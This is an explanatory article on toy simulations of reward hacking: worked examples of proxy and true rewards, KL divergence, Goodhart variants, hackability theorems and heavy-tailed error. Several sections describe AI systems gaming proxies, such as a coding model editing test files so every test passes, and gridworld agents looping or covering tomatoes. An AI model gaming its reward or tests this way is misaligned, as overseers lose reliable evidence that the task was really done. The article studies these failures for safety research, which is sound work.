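# Toy simulations of reward hacking: what they can and cannot show about real policy optimisation

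## What a toy model of reward hacking is

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gains reward in ways that do not serve its designers' purpose. In a well-known case, a program learned to play a boat-racing game and scored highly by looping through the same three targets, but never finished the race. A toy model of reward hacking is a deliberately small simulation of this failure, often a few lines of code in a notebook. Its author defines a true goal, a flawed measure of that goal, and a procedure that increases the measure, then plots whether performance on the true goal also improves.

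Researchers build many of these simulations to better understand how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### Training against a score

A reward is a number that grades an answer or an action. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Policy optimisation changes those probabilities to raise the average reward. It repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores each with the reward, and updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning is the general name for this kind of training.

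No program can compute whether an answer is helpful, so developers optimise a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for the true one. For conversation, the usual proxy is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they will prefer. For code, it is often a test suite, a set of automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that both reduce a complex aim to a single number, and that very different answers can get the same score. A reward model may score an authoritative tone highly because people often preferred that tone in its training data. A program that has memorised the expected outputs can likewise pass a test suite, which looks more objective but checks only outputs.

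The proxy error of an answer is its proxy reward minus its true reward. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round and call the result the proxy gap, so signs need checking when comparing papers.)

### The four parts, and a worked example

Every toy model has four parts: a set of possible answers, a true reward, a proxy reward and an optimiser. The optimiser is any procedure that raises the proxy reward. It starts from a reference policy, which is the policy before any optimisation.

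Suppose a question has three possible replies. A short correct reply has a true reward of 1, a correct reply with an explanation has 2, and a wrong reply padded with paragraphs of text has 0. The proxy reward depends only on length, and is 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The reference policy produces the short reply 70% of the time, the explained one 28% and the padded one 2%. In each round, a crude optimiser multiplies every reply's probability by its proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. With only three replies, we can calculate this without sampling. The first round turns 70, 28 and 2 into 70, 56 and 6. Dividing by their sum, 132, gives 53.0%, 42.4% and 4.5%.

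| Round | Short | Explained | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 53.0% | 42.4% | 4.5% | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 64.4% | 15.5% | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 54.0% | 43.9% | 2.42 | 1.10 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 19.5% | 80.4% | 2.80 | 0.39 |

The proxy reward rises in every round, while the true reward rises until round 3 and then falls towards zero. The padded reply is an exploit, an answer with high proxy reward and low true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that such an answer leads to reward hacking only if its proxy reward exceeds that of the answer with the highest true reward. The padded reply meets this condition because its proxy reward is 3 and the explained reply's is 2. If the padded reply had scored 1.5, the same optimiser would have settled on the explained reply and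 done no lasting harm.

The table shows the difference between reward hacking and over-optimisation, which people often confuse. Between rounds 0 and 3, the padded reply's share grows from 2% to 15.5%. This is already reward hacking, because part of the gain in proxy reward comes from replies that help nobody. The true reward still rises because the explained reply gains more. Over-optimisation, in which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward, begins only after round 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the term in this sense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. So does Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who describes a training score that keeps rising while performance on the things people care about eventually falls.

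Other papers define reward hacking differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Moving from the round 3 policy to the round 6 policy does this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy has left it with less true reward than the reference policy had. Under that definition, reward hacking begins at round 6, where the true reward of 1.10 is below the initial 1.26. The same run therefore contains reward hacking from round 1, round 4 or round 6, depending on the definition.

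The fall is also not inevitable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak effect, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Changing one number in the example switches between them. If the padded reply were correct and had a true reward of 2, the true reward would level off at 2, however long the optimiser ran.

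### Why people build them

Toy models are useful partly because they are fast. A simulation with a few thousand possible answers runs in minutes on a laptop, so a researcher can change one number and run it again. More importantly, a toy model includes the last column of the table, which nobody has in real training. The nearest substitute, human judgement, is expensive to collect in the amounts needed for careful measurement.

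Small environments also make results easier to explain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) argues that simple environments make the learning problem easy and limit confounding factors. It adds that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. That argument is sound, but it applies only to algorithms that fail, and passing a toy test is weak evidence of safety.

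### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Experimenters usually plot the two rewards against the amount of optimisation, and for that they need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. In words: take the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, then average those logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

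Changing a coin's chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. KL divergence depends on direction, so changing the chance from 0.9 back to 0.5 gives 0.51 nats. In the example of the three replies, the true reward peaks when the policy is 0.60 nats from the reference policy, and by round 10 the policy is 2.9 nats away.

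Developers also limit how much a policy changes during training by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence measures the size of the change, regardless of whether the change was good. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that produce a large KL divergence without altering either the proxy reward or the true reward.

Best-of-n is a very common optimiser that leaves the reference policy's probabilities unchanged. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation. For the three replies, best-of-6 gives an average true reward of 1.65, higher than any round in the table. With n at 100, there is an 87% chance of drawing at least one padded reply. Best-of-n always selects a padded reply when it draws one, so the average true reward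 drops to 0.27.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general idea behind reward hacking is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four kinds, which often occur together.

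**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Suppose some tests in a suite pass or fail at random. The top scorer among a thousand programs is then probably both good and lucky. If quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the expected quality of a program that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it with Bayes' rule. This corrects the estimate of quality but leaves the noise in the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some divergence as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

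In an **extremal** failure, strong optimisation pushes answers into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better, so it keeps scoring longer answers higher even after extra words stop helping. The padded reply in the worked example is a failure of this kind. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen either because the proxy was too simple a fit and the misfit was small in the observed range, or because the world works differently in the extreme range.

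In the **causal** case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, and someone intervenes on the proxy. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, answer length may track quality because informative answers tend to be longer. The longer of two existing answers then tends to be the better one, but telling the model to write more words makes its answers longer without making them more informative.

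In the **adversarial** case, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. A coding model rewarded in training for passing tests may edit the test file so that every test passes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the payment.

A notebook toy can reproduce some of these four effects more easily than others. Random noise and a misfit at the extremes take a line of code each. An adversarial effect needs a second decision-maker that responds to the measure, and a toy that applies a fixed update rule to a fixed list of answers doesn't have one. The toy's author can add "edit the tests" to the list as an answer with high proxy reward, but then the author has found the exploit and the optimiser only moves probability onto it.

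### From gridworlds to small testbeds

Small simulations became a shared set of tests in AI safety research with the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. A gridworld is a board of cells, at most ten by ten in their suite, on which an agent moves one step at a time. Each environment has a visible reward, which is the proxy reward, and a hidden performance function, which is the true reward. DeepMind's announcement (2017) said the performance function measures "what we actually want the agent to do". One environment is a miniature of the boat race. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by going round the track, but the performance function counts progress round the track. In another environment, the agent should water tomatoes, but its reward depends on how many look watered,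 and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time on the suite. With some tuning, both did quite well on the visible reward but poorly on the performance function wherever the two differed.

Five years later, Gao and colleagues brought the method to language models. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge, so that they could measure a "true" reward whenever they wanted. Researchers have since documented reward hacking in frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, but mostly after the fact. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that controlled retraining of these systems is impractical because they are expensive and proprietary.

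Because of that gap, researchers have returned to small environments. Çağatan and Zhao rewrote the 2017 gridworlds as text so that language models could play them. *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test reports success, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right and uses the numbers as the rules require. A model that rewrites the test to accept a wrong answer gets the proxy reward but no true reward. Khalifa and colleagues chose the game because the two rewards can differ and computing the true reward exactly still takes little compute, a combination that is rare.

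Countdown-Code is much closer to real training than the three replies above, because a real language model produces the answers and a real training algorithm updates it. Only the two rewards are hand-written. In a notebook toy, the author writes all four parts, including the exploit and how often the reference policy produces it.

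## What it proves that a simulation shows reward hacking

Anyone can redo the arithmetic behind the three replies, so the result is certain in that sense. But that doesn't prove that a language model rewarded for length will end up padding its answers. How strongly a toy model supports a claim depends on what kind of claim it is.

### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that something can happen, because one run is enough if the code is right and the run meets a stated definition. The example with three replies proves that the true reward can rise and then collapse under an optimiser that only raises the proxy reward. It doesn't show how often this happens.

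One run can also refute a general claim, if the toy meets every condition in the claim. The three replies refute the claim that a proxy is safe to optimise as long as it correlates with the true reward. The correlation is 0.64 under the reference policy, and the true reward still ends up far below where it started. Heavy-tailed proxy error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, similarly refutes the claim that a KL penalty always protects the true reward. A counterexample refutes only the claim as worded, though. The three replies don't refute the narrower claim that a proxy is safe if it correlates with the true reward under every policy the optimiser will reach.

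It is harder to show that a mechanism cannot explain an observation, because the argument has to cover every version of the mechanism, which usually takes a proof. For example, if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always raises expected quality, however large the noise. So if the true reward falls in an experiment, noise of that kind cannot be the whole cause.

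A claim about a curve's shape needs evidence that the shape doesn't come from an arbitrary choice, while saying how large something is requires inputs measured on the real system. The table below illustrates the difference with the three replies. The short reply always starts at 70%, the padded reply's starting share varies, and the explained reply makes up the rest.

| Padded share at the start | True reward at the start | Highest true reward | Round of the peak |
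|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.30 | 1.84 | 5 |
| 2% | 1.26 | 1.49 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The true reward still rises and then falls when the padded reply's share is cut tenfold, but when the share is raised fivefold, to 10%, the true reward falls from the first round. With this optimiser, the true reward rises in the first round only if the two rewards correlate positively under the reference policy. The height and position of the peak change in every row. Neither number applies to a real system unless someone has measured how often that system produces the exploit before training, along with the real values of all the toy's other invented inputs.

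### Explaining without predicting

Philosophers of science have discussed how toy models in other fields can explain anything when their numbers are invented. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe such models as highly idealised and extremely simple, and argue that their purpose is to give individual scientists understanding. They distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to an established theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. For example, a model of a single planet circling the sun is embedded in Newton's mechanics, which an astronomer can use to work out how much leaving out the other planets matters. They argue that embedded models can, under certain conditions, give an understanding of how something actually happens, while important autonomous models sometimes show only how it could happen.

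Notebook models of reward hacking are mostly autonomous, meaning they are not built within an established theory of the systems they represent. The mathematics of a given optimiser is exact, but no such theory covers what a large network learns from its reward, so nobody can calculate how much it matters that the toy model has three possible answers and a language model has an astronomical number.

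The three replies do explain why the exploit eventually wins. Each round multiplies the ratio of padded to explained replies by 3/2. The ratio starts at 1 to 14, and padded replies overtake in round 7. If it started at one to a million, they would still overtake in round 35. Making an exploit rarer therefore only delays its win under this optimiser, but we can't infer from this when an exploit would take over in a real training run. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, thinks toy models need no special philosophical account. He argues that a simple, highly idealised model can be accurate in the same way as a complex one, but trades precision for generality.

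Either way, a researcher has to separate the results that come from the mechanism from those that come from the made-up details. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended building several models of the same phenomenon with different simplifications, and trusting the results they share. He called this the "intersection of independent lies".

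It is hard to make the models' false assumptions independent. If ten notebooks use different reward functions but all give the optimiser a fixed list of answers, their agreement is no evidence about a model that can invent new exploits. Even sympathetic readers claim little for this method of comparing models. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* notes that Levins wasn't offering a guarantee of truth, and *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) defends agreement between models as "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

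### Nearly every proxy is hackable

It is easy to show in a notebook that a proxy is hackable. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a single change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward is enough. Whether such a change exists depends on which policies are allowed.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy reward counts them. Counting is safe here because the two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than the most valuable room alone, so a higher count never means a lower true reward. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning just the kitchen, so the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable.

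This safety depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, counting is hackable even with the original values. If it cleans both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise cleans nothing, the average count is 1.2 and the average value is 1.5. Always cleaning the kitchen gives a lower count, 1, but a higher value, 2.

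Skalse and his co-authors prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy and a true reward are hackable unless one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). In a bandit, a problem with a single choice and a single reward, equivalence means that the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

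A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and proxy rewards of 1, 3 and 4, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that picks C with some probability and A otherwise matches B's true reward on average when it picks C one third of the time, and B's proxy reward when it picks C two thirds of the time. Between those probabilities, the policy is better than B by the true reward but worse by the proxy. For example, if it picks A and C equally often, its average is 2.5 under both rewards, which is above B's true reward of 2 but below its proxy reward of 3. The proxy avoids this only if B's proxy reward is exactly one third of the way from A's to C's, as its true reward is.

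The theorem still holds when restricted to all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy reward, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there are always non-trivial pairs of reward functions that are neither hackable nor equivalent, as with the eight cleaning policies.

When a notebook's policy can take any probabilities, and its proxy is not constant or a rescaled copy of the true reward, a hackable pair of policies exists before the author writes any code. Finding that pair is very weak evidence of danger, and it doesn't show where an optimiser will end up. With A, B and C, the optimiser that multiplies probabilities by the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, whatever the starting probabilities, and it ends on C, the best answer. The cleaning robot with the valuable kitchen also does well under full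 optimisation, because it gets the highest count by cleaning all three rooms. Counting rooms would do harm only if something like a weak battery forced the robot to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms.

Skalse and his co-authors acknowledge this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They chose a strict definition to avoid assuming anything about the path an optimiser takes. Elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from the theorem, but the claim about safe optimisation needs evidence about optimisers.

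### How often the true reward actually falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, collected evidence of this sort by running an optimiser in thousands of small random environments. Some were grids up to 14 cells across, and some of these had a cliff along the bottom row. Others were branching trees, or environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. One served as the true reward, and they blended the other into it in increasing proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to almost unrelated. They then computed the policy each proxy produces at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

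Their main measure is the normalised drop height, which is the highest true reward reached at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. They first rescale each reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The three replies have a drop height of 0.74, since the true reward peaks at 1.49 out of a possible 2 and ends at 0.

Almost all of the pairs of true and proxy rewards in these experiments are hackable by the theorem, but full optimisation lowered the true reward, compared with stopping earlier, in only 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. Small drops were much more common than large ones.

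The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski's team sampled environments and rewards. No one trains a chatbot on a random blend of two random rewards, so the figure is not an estimate for real training. The patterns are more likely to carry over to real training. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops, which tended to come earlier. Agents that gave more weight to the future had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring for anyone using small environments to study larger ones.

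### The geometry of the fall

Karwowski and colleagues also explain why the true reward rises and then falls. Three new replies illustrate their argument. A wrong reply scores 0 on both rewards. A concise correct reply has a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of 2, while a wordy correct reply has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 3. The policy initially gives each reply a probability of one third. Any policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three replies.

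Steepest ascent moves the point in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it takes probability from the wrong reply, giving a fifth of it to the concise reply and four fifths to the wordy one, and both rewards rise. When the wrong reply's probability reaches zero, the policy is 40% concise and 60% wordy, and the true reward has risen from 1.67 to 2.4. The point is now on an edge of the triangle, where the only way to raise the proxy reward is to replace concise replies with wordy ones. The true reward therefore falls to 2 while the proxy reward rises from 2.6 to 3.

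The same thing happens in larger environments. A policy's average reward is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each state (with later steps counting for less) by the reward for that action there, then adding up the results. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. In the example, the directions of the proxy and true rewards are 38 degrees apart, after subtracting each reward's average over the three replies. If the angle is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy is certain to raise the true reward as long as the policy stays inside the solid. The path has to bend at each face, and after any bend it may point away from the true reward. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance shrinks along the path, so the risk that the true reward falls grows with more optimisation. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

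This account assumes that the optimiser roughly follows steepest ascent, but the multiplying optimiser in the original three-reply example does not. The two rewards in that example are 120 degrees apart, so steepest ascent would lower the true reward immediately. Instead, the true reward rose for three rounds because multiplication moves very little probability onto a reply that starts at 2%.

### Stopping early

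The geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimising, given an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. Beyond that point, the next step would reduce the reward under at least one reward function within angle θ of the proxy, and that function could be the true reward.

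In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 2.16 inside the triangle and 0.71 along the edge. With θ at 38 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops the run at the edge, where the true reward peaks. If the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.56, the run continues along the edge, and the true reward falls by 0.4. If the proxy is perfect and people do prefer wordy replies, a bound of 38 degrees is still valid, but the rule stops at 2.6 and needlessly gives up the last 0.4.

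In the random environments, the rule prevented every drop. It also led to a large loss of true reward, from about 10% on average in the environments with random transitions to about 44% in the grids with a cliff. Karwowski and his co-authors call the size of this loss somewhat surprising, and recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

They could also calculate the angle exactly, because they had written both rewards. In real training nobody knows the angle, so they suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a sample of expert judgements. I expect the estimate to be least reliable for answers unlike anything in the data, which is where exploits are likely to be.

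### From a fall to a catastrophe

A drop height measures how far a policy falls from its peak, but a policy can fall a long way and still be useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a proxy leads to something much worse. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes. In their setup, a designer fixes the proxy in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

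Whether a policy's performance is catastrophic can be judged against two reference points. One is the best a policy can do when it contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot running an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the outcome of skilfully optimising a goal unrelated to the designer's. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two.

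The paper includes its own toy problem. There is an endless list of outcomes. Each is safe with probability p_safe and attainable with probability p_att, all independently. The proxy ranks the outcomes, and the agent brings about the highest-ranked one that is attainable. For the result to be safe with probability V, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(V ‖ p_safe)

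Here the KL divergence, measured in bits, is between two coins with those chances of heads. The factor 1/p_att appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent passes over about a million entries before finding one it can bring about. If the designer has checked only the top thousand, the chance that the agent picks a checked outcome is about one in a thousand.

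If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, the KL term is 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.33 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have far larger inputs in mind. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These sizes are guesses, although the theorem does establish how the requirement grows.

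The assumption most open to challenge is that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because they generalise from the examples they have seen. The paper responds with a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. The factor then depends on the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, but it assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead held a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a million, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor would shrink from a million to about 1.6. Which assumption is closer to reality is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

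The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than the uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. The result shows only that such an amount exists, not how to find it.

The three researchers have since changed what they mean by catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explain that their earlier approach relied on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The bounds remain valid as mathematics, but it becomes less clear that falling below the threshold deserves the name. The new definition uses a baseline value, which is what happens if no one deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. For a number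 η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

(1 − η) × baseline value + η × orthogonal value.

One example is a 48-by-48 grid with one cell that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. Past human effort has already brought the state close to the good cell, and it would keep getting closer without the agent. The baseline value, which is the true reward without the agent, is about 7.8, and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent whose true reward peaks at 9.5 and then drops to 8 has over-optimised, but people are still better off than without it. If its true reward drops to 3.9, halfway between the baseline and orthogonal values, the agent is 0.5-catastrophic.

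Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would recognise any path across this grid as a catastrophe. Their more intuitive example is Minecraft, where replacing a city that someone spent years building with random blocks would be a real loss. A notebook author who wants to claim more than over-optimisation has to add both reference values to the plot and justify them on grounds outside the toy. The original three replies have neither value. Their starting reward of 1.26 is the average for an unoptimised model, not what the user would have had without a model.

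## Choosing the error in the proxy reward

In the example with three replies, the author set the proxy error by hand to 0 for the short and explained replies and 3 for the padded one. A notebook with thousands of answers needs a rule for generating errors, usually a probability distribution. For each answer, the author draws a true reward V and an error X, then adds them to get the proxy reward U = V + X.

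The rule for choosing the error largely determines what the plot will show. Under one popular rule, the true reward can never fall. Under another, a policy that barely changes can gain unlimited proxy reward but no true reward.

### Independent Gaussian error

The simplest rule draws V and X independently from normal (Gaussian) distributions with means of zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy reward u is then

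E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance. It is easy to see why when both variances are 1. An answer that scores u has some true reward v and an error of u − v, and the probability of that combination is proportional to exp(−(v² + (u − v)²)/2). This is a symmetrical curve with its peak at v = u/2, so on average half the score is quality and half is luck.

For best-of-n, the only other quantity needed is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward has a variance of 2, so its expected maximum is √2 times as large, and the expected true reward of the selected sample is half the proxy's expected maximum.

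| n | Maximum of n standard normal draws | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

As n grows, the proxy overstates the quality of the chosen answer by more and more, but the true reward keeps rising. More noise slows the rise without reversing it. With an error variance of 9, the proxy reward at n = 1,000 is 10.25 and the true reward is only 1.03, which is still more than the 0.56 at n = 16. Gao and colleagues prove the identity for normal error, and show that it holds approximately for error of any shape within a small enough range if the true reward is normal. A notebook built on this rule therefore cannot reproduce the decline they measured with real reward models.

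The same is true if replies are either right or wrong, with a true reward of 1 or 0. Suppose half the replies are right and the error is normal with a variance of 1. A score of s then multiplies the odds that the reply is right by exp(s − ½). A reply that scores 3 is right 92% of the time, and one that scores 5, 99%. But best-of-N approaches certainty slowly as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives a formula for the shortfall in this setting. By its leading term, about a fifth of the shortfall at a thousand samples remains at a million.

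### How heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can protect the true reward from errors in the proxy. Their answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. An error whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential errors are light-tailed.

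Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution of reward with a finite mean. However high a target average someone names, and however small a KL divergence, another distribution reaches the target within that divergence. The proof builds it directly. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Rewards above t are worth at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

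(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(reward > t) )

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows because the policy produces outputs that are rarer under the reference policy, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product of the two goes to zero. The next table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 10, a value that raises the average reward by 10 to 15 points in every cell.

| Threshold t | New share above t | Tail 1/t³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
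|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the most efficient way to gain proxy reward is to produce an extremely high-scoring answer very occasionally. This strategy never becomes more efficient with an exponential tail, and it does not work with a normal tail.

The second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average can move, and that movement shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. A third theorem extends the first from distributions of reward to language models. Writing text only appends tokens (words or fragments of words), and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution of texts, there is a policy that produces it.

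Together these give the main result, which applies when the true reward is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Because they differ so little from the reference policy, their true reward is no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name is stronger than the definition, since the true reward doesn't fall below its starting level.

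The theorems prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row of the table, rewards above the threshold have a probability of one in 10¹⁸ under the reference policy, so no training run would sample one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the KL divergence is more likely to grow than to vanish under an ordinary KL penalty, which would allow the true reward to grow too.

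They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, and they describe a toy model of it. In the model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks are rarer under the reference policy, so they increase the KL divergence, and the policy has to offset this by hacking less often or giving up quality. Once hacks supply most of the proxy reward, the policy loses less of that reward by giving up quality.

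### Why light tails and independence are enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward V without limit if V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Under a penalty of β per nat, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(U/β), where U = V + X is the proxy reward. This factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second term doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the true reward shifts exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect.

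If the true reward and the error are both standard normal and β = 0.5, optimisation raises the average of each from 0 to 2. The policy moves 4 nats from the reference policy, twice as far as a perfect proxy would require for the same average true reward, but the error does no other harm. If the error X is heavy-tailed, exp(X/β) has an infinite average for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

The distinction between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error also matters beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues study an optimiser that accepts any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If they again assume independence and place slightly stronger conditions on the tails, the expected true reward grows without limit when the error is light-tailed and returns to its starting value when it is heavy-tailed.

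If the error has a heavy tail of 1/x³, we can compare answers with a true reward of 3 to answers with a true reward of 0. Among answers that score 20, the ratio of better to worse answers is 1.9 times what it was before selection. Among answers that score 200, it is only 1.06 times what it was. An extreme score comes almost entirely from an extreme error, so it carries almost no information about quality. A notebook with independent heavy-tailed error can therefore show the true reward rising and then falling back to its starting level, but heavy tails alone won't take it lower.

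### When the error depends on the answer

The true reward can fall below its starting level only if the error is related to it, and in that case even Gaussian error can cause the fall. In the earlier example, replies are right or wrong with equal probability. Suppose the error's variance stays at 1 for right replies but rises to 4 for wrong ones, perhaps because the reward model has seen fewer replies like them. The error still averages zero for both. The chance that a reply is right then peaks at 70%, at a score of 1.33. It drops to 45% at a score of 3 and to 1.5% at a score of 5, where it was 99% with equal variances.

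As n grows, best-of-n first raises this policy's accuracy and then lowers it to nearly zero. Best-of-2 returns a right reply 59% of the time, up from 50%. In a sample of 1,000, the best of the 500 or so wrong replies scores about 6.1 on average and the best of the right ones about 4.0, so best-of-n nearly always returns a wrong reply. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) develops a theory of such cases, in which scores are normally distributed with different means and variances for correct and incorrect responses. The theory correctly predicted the n at which accuracy peaks in simulations on synthetic data.

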